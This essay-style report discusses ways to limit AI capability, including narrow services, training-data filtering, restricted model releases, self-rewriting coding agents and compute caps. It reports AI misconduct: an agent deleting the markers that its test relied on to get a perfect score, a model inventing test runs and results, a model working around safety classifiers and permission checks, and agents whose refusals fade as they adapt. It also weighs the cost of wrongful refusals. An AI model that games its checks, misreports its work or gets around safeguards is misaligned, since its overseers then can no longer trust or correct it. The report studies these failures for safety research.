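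Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could also design experiments using only its probabilistic predictions. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Researchers would learn nothing about which is right from an experiment that should succeed half the time under either theory. An experiment that should succeed 90 per cent of the time under one theory and 10 per cent under the other would remove about half of their uncertainty on average. The predictor could recommend the second experiment and leave a person or a simple robot to carry it out.

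This works less well when learning requires a long series of quick actions in the real world. AlphaGo could practise safely because Go is easy to simulate. A robot learning to handle unfamiliar objects has to try each grip before choosing the next one, and it would learn very slowly if it had to wait for a person each time.

On the economic argument, Drexler concedes that speed decides the outcome in some cases, such as missile defence and share trading, but he does not think these cases force people to hand over strategy. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, from which a leader in a hurry could choose within minutes. Drexler may underestimate how quickly this choice becomes a formality, as it did in chess, but the leader can at least refuse the options.

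Even where speed matters, an agent can be autonomous without being general. A trading program may act in microseconds but have permission only to trade certain shares up to a fixed amount. A 2025 proposal called Bounded AI would let a system act independently in one field while keeping it too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. The system's developers would have to show that its effects stay within acceptable limits, inside and outside the field, and that people could interrupt it in time if they turned out to be wrong about those limits.

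The proposal depends on a range of ability that is high enough to be useful and low enough to be safe. AlphaFold shows that this is possible in at least one field. Supporters also pointed out in early 2025 that language models had uneven abilities, since o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but did not play noughts and crosses perfectly. This is weak evidence, because a gap that nobody designed may disappear in the next model. Evidence from people on whether abilities can be separated is mixed. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of ability, but dyslexia can impair reading without affecting general intelligence.

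Some fields may have no safe range. Medical research is a difficult case because much of the knowledge used to cure diseases could also help cause them. Supporters of Bounded AI exclude the full automation of AI safety research because people don't understand the field well enough to say what the limits should be. The limits must also cover any software or tools connected to the model.

Many customers would lose little from using a weaker system. People often ask chatbots for facts, summaries or ideas, which don't usually require the most intelligent model. But the most common requests aren't necessarily the most valuable. A law firm might ask for 99 summaries and one argument that wins a case, and choose its supplier for the quality of that argument. Weaker models could therefore handle most requests while companies still competed to build the strongest one.

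### Finding a drug both ways

Suppose a laboratory wants a drug that blocks a particular protein. If it uses narrow services, one program predicts the protein's shape, another proposes molecules that might fit, and another estimates how poisonous each would be. A robot then makes and tests the best candidates, and the laboratory gets a ranked list of molecules with measurements. A person has to choose the protein, decide which molecules are worth making, work out why a promising one failed, and tell the program that proposes molecules what to change. With a general agent, the laboratory would state its aim, provide a budget and access to the robot, and let the agent do everything up to human trials.

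To compare the two designs, assume that each round of the search takes one day of computing and ten days of laboratory work. The person who connects the services adds three days to each round. The search takes 20 rounds, and the human trials take six years. These figures are invented.

| | Services joined by a person | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 14 days | 11 days |
| Search of 20 rounds | 280 days | 220 days |
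| Search and human trials | 2,470 days | 2,410 days |

The person adds 60 days to the search but only about 2.5 per cent to the whole project, because the trials take the same time in both designs. Drexler points out that law and medical ethics require human oversight of such research anyway. If the agent also learned more from each test and needed only 15 rounds, its search would take 165 days, and the project with services would take about 5 per cent longer than the agent's.

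In return, the laboratory avoids giving any one system the whole goal. Drexler quotes a warning that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, because nothing in its instructions forbids it. A program that only proposes molecules has finished its task when it returns the list. The services can still be misused, since a program that predicts which molecules are poisonous could help someone looking for a poison.

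The person's part slows the search by a much larger factor if the rest of the work speeds up. If computing and laboratory work each take half a day, a round lasts four days with the person and one day without. The agent then finishes its search in 20 days, while the services need 80. The laboratory could narrow the gap by having the person approve a budget and a list of permitted experiments in advance, instead of reviewing every batch. If the person then needed only half a day per round, the search would take 30 days. But software would have to choose the molecules and decide how to respond to failures. The laboratory would have rebuilt much of the agent from its narrow services, although the resulting system could still only look for drugs.

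## Removing one dangerous ability: filtered training data and restricted releases

Most customers want one model that can do many things, so companies keep selling general models. A developer can still try to remove a single dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, and leave the rest of the model alone. One way is to keep the dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the weights never contain the ability, but then even users who could be trusted with it go without. The developer can instead train the model on everything and withhold the ability from most users, though someone without permission may still find a way to use it.

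### Leaving a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested training-data filtering in detail, focusing mainly on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't screen the requests people make on their own computers, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. Refusal training and unlearning offer little protection because a few hundred steps of further training usually undo them.

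The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. The questions cover subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, and a model that can't answer them presumably knows little about closely related dangerous material.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for about 6,000 terms, such as "pathogen", that are common in writing on biological threats and rare elsewhere. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, gives the total as more than 400 million documents in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*. About 92 per cent of them contained too few of the terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then classified the rest, so that the filter would not throw out a harmless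 biology text for using two of the listed words. This second stage used 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the main model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. For a third, they used the second stage only in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed there to about 5 per cent.

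The result was hard to measure because a model can score well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Random guessing gives 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer gives 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. In the first, they removed questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the answer choices alone. In the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the choices together.

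On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but answered more questions correctly than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no noticeable loss from filtering in ordinary knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

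The researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training each model for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. They also still lacked the knowledge after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking even though the articles had nothing to do with biological threats. An honest company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

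Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. The researchers expect the shortage of suitable text to be the larger obstacle, because WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

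Filtering does not help when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use a scientific text in the prompt, and a model without that ability would be little use to scientists. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

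O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the dangerous text through a search tool could also read it without the model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may not understand a paper they have found, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult papers.

### Finer filters and larger models

Anthropic published a similar experiment, also in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. Its accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. That drop is a third of the model's margin over the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but only 2.9 percentage points. The researchers found no significant loss on general knowledge,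 mathematics, code or prose.

A stricter threshold would have removed more text. But a filter that is too aggressive first weakens a model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology, because those subjects share the most text with the dangerous ones.

The researchers also found it hard to judge a filter in advance. In a test on documents an AI had written for the purpose, the best filter was a large model instructed to spot harmful content. But when they added it as a second check to the filter for their real training data, the resulting model answered the dangerous questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, a developer may have to train a model to find out whether a filter works, which is very expensive for frontier models.

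A filter can discard less harmless text by working on smaller pieces. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. If an article on a city's history has one paragraph about how its hospitals treated cholera, a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of the article. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead. This reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities.

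They also trained models over a hundredfold range of scale and found that filtering worked better on larger ones. With the filter, the largest model needed 7,000 times as much training compute to learn the same amount about medicine. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at piecing together a missing subject from hints in the remaining text. The filtered models could still learn to respond properly to medical questions, which suggests that a model does not need to know a subject well to handle requests about it safely.

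It is unclear how well this carries over to frontier models, because their developers publish little about it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none said precisely what it had removed or how well the filter had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

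### One model under two names

Filtering training data removes an ability for everyone, including vaccine researchers who have good reasons to use it. In June 2026 Anthropic used a restricted release instead, offering one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a rival model, which is called distillation. Anthropic's system card describes a similar fallback for work on developing frontier language models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions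 to companies that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure, and planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions involved a fallback, but the rate can be much higher for users in particular fields. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology and all 20 fall back to Opus. The overall rate is then only 2 per cent, although the biologists have lost the new model completely. This is close to Anthropic's intended policy, which was to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry until it could build a narrower classifier. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of redirected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

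The biologists could still get an answer from Opus, so their loss was the difference between the two models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped its own protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, which gives some idea of how large that difference was.

A developer can change this kind of limit at any time because it controls the servers that run the model. Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government directive. Nobody could have cut off access if people had already downloaded the weights. A developer can also loosen a classifier without retraining the model, so *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that put harmless exam questions to Fable, warns that its results are only a snapshot.

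Anthropic loosened the limit in September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable users may now look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. They still may not look for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers need that skill more often than defenders, who usually have the source code. Anthropic expected the safeguards to block fewer requests by mistake than at the launch of Fable 5, but more than with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. It kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Unless classifiers become more accurate, legitimate users may therefore face more refusals as models improve.

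The ability Anthropic withheld was considerable. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers sent those tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also gives ordinary business customers some of this ability without giving them access to the model itself. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. This resembles Drexler's narrow services, except that the underlying model is general-purpose.

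### The cost of restricting GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its own safety rules. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would make the model widely available but at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Other defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, a scheme that requires organisations and individuals to prove who they are.

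OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much of this work the model completes with each kind of access. One common defensive task is to build a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real, so that engineers know which flaws to repair first. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks with standard access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Without special access, a security engineer therefore loses nearly all of the model's usefulness for such work. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced requests, many of which fell outside the scheme's purpose.

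In biology, limits on AI also make it less useful to people with no dangerous aims. OpenAI tested the model's own refusals, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio separately tested the model with its safeguards in place.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: most dangerous requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |
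| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra was safer in both tests, but its wrongful refusals at least doubled. OpenAI said in its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra handled unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. That may be true across all subjects, but it was not true for biology in these tests.

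A rise of a few percentage points in wrongful refusals can matter a great deal when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one biology request in 1,000 is harmful and that SecureBio's rates apply to all of them. Among 100,000 requests, Astra would then refuse about 17 more harmful ones than its predecessor and about 3,700 more harmless ones. That is roughly 220 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. If each wrongful refusal wastes five dollars of someone's time, stopping one more harmful request costs about $1,100. Whether that is cheap or expensive depends on whether the request would have helped someone make a weapon or came from a curious student. The true cost may well be lower, because test questions are often harder to classify than everyday ones.

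Safeguards can reduce usefulness in ways other than refusals. OpenAI warned that its own might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Special access reduces these losses for the people who get it, but a well-known hospital will find it easier than an independent researcher to prove its good intentions.

### When the ability is still in the weights

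Withholding an ability protects the public only while the safeguards work. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of using Fable 5 as though it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them before they do much harm.

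The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so they would not help if someone stole the weights. Filtering the training data would still offer some protection, as it does for open-weight models. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra and restricts who can use them.

The model also keeps the ability, whatever its users ask for. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic checked. OpenAI learned from an attack its agents carried out that summer and added a separate system to Astra that looks for actions the user did not authorise.

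Filtering and restricted release can support each other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. They found that filtered models can use information in the prompt, which would be an advantage here. A trusted vaccine researcher could use the model with the database, while someone who stole the weights would not have the database. This would work better for facts that someone can look up than for skills that take practice.

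### Where the dangerous ability is also the useful one

Both approaches require someone to define the dangerous ability. For biological threats, a list of 6,000 terms was a good start, but skill at AI research has no such distinctive terms to filter for. OpenAI measures it by asking models to find bugs, make code run faster, train small language models and win data-science competitions. Astra solved 78 per cent of the tasks in a test based on bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Programmers pay for the same skill, so a filter that removed it would also remove much of the reason to buy the model.

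O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but fails on broad tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. This could explain why, when other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not test general skills, but if they are right, reasoning and debugging should be at least as hard to filter out as toxicity, because traces of them appear throughout the data.

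The parts of research that AI still does badly depend even less on specific facts. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, rated it below expert level at the foresight and judgement that researchers need when feedback is slow and expensive. No set of documents contains that skill, so a developer could not keep a model from acquiring it by deleting documents from the training data.

Some narrower filtering may be worthwhile. Chen, Tucker and colleagues propose leaving out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers, sabotage their work or cheat on its training targets. A model trained this way might know less about how to do these things while remaining almost as useful to ordinary customers. It would also know less about AI safety, which is a drawback for developers who hope to use AI in safety research.

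Some evidence suggests that general ability can make up for missing specialist training. Anthropic tested Mythos-class models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Such predictions are used in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the models for this task, yet they did better than specialised programs. The models had presumably read a great deal of biology, so the result doesn't prove that a filter would have failed, but it suggests that removing only the obviously dangerous documents may leave enough for a good reasoner to work with. Rathi and Radford's result points the other way, though they removed a whole field and their models were probably much weaker reasoners.

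Withholding faces a similar problem. A classifier can recognise a question about viruses fairly easily, but a request to speed up a slow program looks much the same whether the program trains a frontier model or schedules buses. A developer could ask customers who they are and what they are working on, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, but it would have to question nearly everyone who writes software. To withhold general ability, it would have to keep the model from most customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations. Anthropic gave up most of the model's possible sales while the restriction lasted.

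Even that would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, because the company that built a model employs the people best placed to use it for AI research. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 partly by using it extensively in its own daily work, and concluded that the model could not replace its senior researchers but did speed up their work in many circumstances.

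## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Most AI models are already limited in how they can change themselves. Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so conversations with users don't change them. Engineers can then test the weights once and know that every customer gets the same ones.

Freezing a model's weights makes it less useful as the world changes. If its training data ends in March and a software library changes its commands in June, the model will keep writing code for the old version. A user can explain the change, but has to explain it again in the next conversation. Developers can retrain the model, but this is expensive and they have to test it again. They can also let the weights change during use, a method called test-time training, but then users are running a model the developers haven't tested.

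A common workaround is to leave the weights alone and change the software around them, which Chen and colleagues call the harness. It includes the model's instructions, tools and stored memories, and the code that controls when the model runs and stops. A search tool can fetch the library's new manual, and a memory file can record that the old commands fail. An agent that writes code can also build a tool for converting old programs. Changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely, whereas a corrected answer is gone when the task ends and test-time training lasts for a session. People can at least read the harness, which they can't do with weights.

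An agent that edits its own harness needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep.

### Demanding a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite would help.

The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings and a utility function that defines success. It then searches through possible rewrites and proofs. It makes a rewrite once it has proved that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search. It therefore doesn't make a small improvement when waiting for a larger one has higher expected utility.

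Some of these proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine with almost no downside, the machine can prove that it helps without calculating by how much. But the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and the search for proofs can be very slow. The initial version of the search gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10^20. At a billion steps a second, the search could take more than 3,000 years to give that program a single step. The machine can replace its search method with a faster one, but only after it finds a proof that the replacement helps.

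It is also unclear what the axioms would be for a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool that runs tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and its task, and a tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most such changes help, so they test each one instead.

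Letting an agent rewrite itself without proof gives up less safety than it seems to, because a proof protects only what the utility function includes. If the function rewards speed and ignores privacy, an agent that requires proof might still prove that it should delete its privacy checks.

### Keeping what passes the test

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which combines a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a short program and two tools. One tool runs commands. The other displays files and can edit them only by overwriting the whole file.

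In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, the most promising agents attempted 200 in all. About half of the new agents could still edit code. Those joined the archive, even if they scored worse than their parents, and the system discarded the rest.

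The system is more likely to select parents that score well and have few offspring. If neither has any offspring, an agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20 per cent. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, while the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be selected. This keeps the search from concentrating on one early success. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

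Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source Python projects, while Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part of the method switched off.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
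| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The agent's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering, such as the ability to replace a single passage in a file, or to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

These results give a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by limiting self-modification. When the original agent makes every change, the SWE-bench score still rises by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so self-modification by improved agents accounts for the other 11. This estimate is uncertain, because a score near 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the comparison uses one run of each version. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, more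 than twice as much as either of the first two restricted versions. Removing the archive reduced the score gain far more than limiting self-modification did, which suggests that developers could restrict what an agent changes and still get much of the benefit by keeping many versions.

Some of the improvements carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the gain after changing the model was only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second is weak evidence.

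The system could not change the model's weights, the rules for choosing parents or the way the archive worked. The agents ran in a sandbox with strict time limits, and people monitored their code. Zhang and colleagues fixed the search rules because letting the system change them too might have required far more computing power. They accept that the frozen model limits what the agents can achieve, and suggest letting later systems rewrite the training code too.

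### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and that they had all passed, when it had made up both the command and the result.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. An agent got up to one point for avoiding such imitations and another for using real tools throughout, averaged over three tasks.

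One agent scored 1.67 points without tampering with the check. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its ancestry, but it still had the fault. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, it had removed the code that added them, so the check could not detect the fault.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was not hidden. But the code that produced the evidence was part of the agent, so the agent could edit it. A developer who wants a test to stay fixed therefore has to protect the records the test relies on as well as the scoring program. The researchers could see the deletion by reading the code, which would be much harder if the agent had made thousands of changes or if the change were in a model's weights.

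### Newer self-editing agents

Later systems have loosened some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and its performance improved in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the combined productivity of an agent and its descendants, which makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent, from late 2025, changes its tools while working on a problem, so there is no finished version to test beforehand.

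Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the way it improves itself. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed describe the first kind. The original Darwin Gödel Machine is also of the first kind, while Hyperagents is closer to the second. These systems are compared mainly on task performance, and a higher score does not show whether an agent still refuses dangerous requests.

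### How safety changed as agents adapted

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents change in harmful ways as they improve themselves, without anyone attacking them. They called this "misevolution" and looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

Refusals fell most when the agent had a memory of its earlier work. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and spent three rounds solving SWE-bench problems and writing down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put these notes in its prompt and asked it to write harmful programs. It refused only about half of these requests, down from nearly all before it had the notes.

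In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps another model followed, to improve its score on ordinary programming tasks. The final workflow made three attempts and combined them into one answer, much like one of the improvements the Darwin Gödel Machine found. When the request was harmful, the last step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous.

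| Part that changed | Harmful requests | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The weights were frozen in both experiments, so a safety test of the model alone would have given the same result before and after, although the agent had become much more dangerous. The cause of the change in the memory experiment is less clear. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience uncritically. But comparing agents with and without notes can't show whether the advice in the notes mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect.

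An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety fell sharply. In other tests, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. A medical agent whose memories showed reassurance earning good feedback told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models tested never acted unsafely in these cases without the memories, but did so 71.8 per cent of the time on average with them, or 51.4 per cent if the prompt said to treat the memories only as a reference.

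Safety declined more gradually when the models' weights changed. Shao and colleagues studied models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions. Safety fell in all of these models, even though their training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training. A separate agent that learned to use a computer by practising on its failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

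The tools agents made were a risk even when the model itself had not deteriorated. In 25 tests, agents first made a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking a compressed file, and then were given a similar job where using the tool carelessly could be dangerous. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of these second jobs went wrong, because the tool was insecure or the agent used it without the necessary checks. Agents were even worse at judging other people's software. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular projects, the best of six models refused to turn the project into a tool only 7.3 per cent of the time. Asking that model to check for safety first raised the rate to 69 per cent, so many of its failures came from not checking.

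These results are for particular models from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. But the method of comparing an agent before and after it adapts would work for any model. A developer could repeat the safety tests whenever the agent's memory or workflow changes, though an agent that learns from every customer would need almost constant testing.

### When an agent outgrows its evidence

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to limit how far an agent can change itself. An agent keeps an edit because the edit improves some score, but the same edit may make that score a worse guide to future performance. The paper calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

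The argument relies on a measure of capacity called the VC dimension. Suppose a program sorts points on a line into two groups, using a curve that is positive for one group and negative for the other. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so it can match only simple patterns. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can match any grouping of ten points. Its VC dimension is 10, and a perfect score on ten points is no evidence that it will be right about an eleventh.

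Leaving out constants and smaller terms, learning theory guarantees that a program trained on n examples will have an error rate within about

√(d/n)

of the best that its family of possible programs can achieve, where d is the family's capacity. With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, this term is 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the capacity grows to 10,000, the term is 1. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the guarantee is then empty. Restoring the original precision would take a million examples.

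Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a guarantee of this kind, regardless of the pattern behind the data, if and only if there is a fixed bound on the capacity of everything it could turn itself into. The bound must cover all the reachable programs taken together, because keeping each version small isn't enough if the agent can choose among an unlimited variety of small versions. Changing only the training procedure doesn't matter in the same way, because the agent still searches the same family of programs, using a different method.

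Zhang and colleagues point out that Python code can express any computable process, so an agent free to write any amount of it has no such bound. Limiting the length of the editable code would set one. There are only about 2^L programs of up to L bits, so the family of such programs has a capacity of at most about L. At eight bits per character, 125 characters of editable code would allow a capacity of up to 1,000, and the error term for 10,000 examples would be about 0.3. The frozen model doesn't add to this capacity, however many weights it has, because the agent can't change it. Freezing the weights therefore helps greatly to keep capacity low, provided that the agent can't bring in other code or data.

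Wang and colleagues propose a rule called Two-Gate, which has two conditions. A new version must stay within a fixed family whose capacity is at most K. It must also beat the old version on separate test examples by more than twice the error term, plus a small margin. With high probability, every change that passes is a real improvement.

The rule would reject many useful changes. With K at 100, 10,000 test examples and a margin of 0.02, each new version would have to lower the error rate by 22 percentage points. An agent that starts with an 80 per cent error rate could have at most three changes accepted. With 200 examples, the most that any agent faced in the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the error term is about 0.7, so no change could pass. Yet several of that system's improvements carried over to a benchmark it had not trained on. The formula describes the worst case, and an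 agent without a guarantee may still learn well. A limit can also be too tight. Wang and colleagues show that moving a learner to a machine with a small fixed memory can make a learnable task unlearnable.

Two-Gate also needs protection from the agent. Loosening the rule that blocks its changes could help an agent raise its score, and the agent that deleted its markers did something similar. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the capacity bound. They acknowledge that the last option raises the question of what would protect that requirement, and don't claim to have fully answered it.

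*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human oversight. When people correct an agent, they give it a finite number of examples of what they want. If its capacity keeps growing, it could satisfy every correction without learning the general lesson, just as the flexible curve matched all ten points. This worry is plausible but goes further than the theorem, which shows that learning is no longer guaranteed but not how often it fails.

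The guarantee also assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the examples. After the software library changes in June, tests written in March no longer measure what customers need, and an agent could pass both conditions while getting worse at its job. The rule would offer no protection until someone collected new examples.

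## Ceilings on training compute and bans on superintelligence

A developer who voluntarily limits its own systems, by filtering data or freezing weights, does not restrict other developers. A law can bind every developer in a country, but inspectors must be able to check compliance. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and nobody can test a system before it exists. Most proposals to cap intelligence by law therefore cap training compute, which a developer can calculate before training starts.

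For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10^25 operations.

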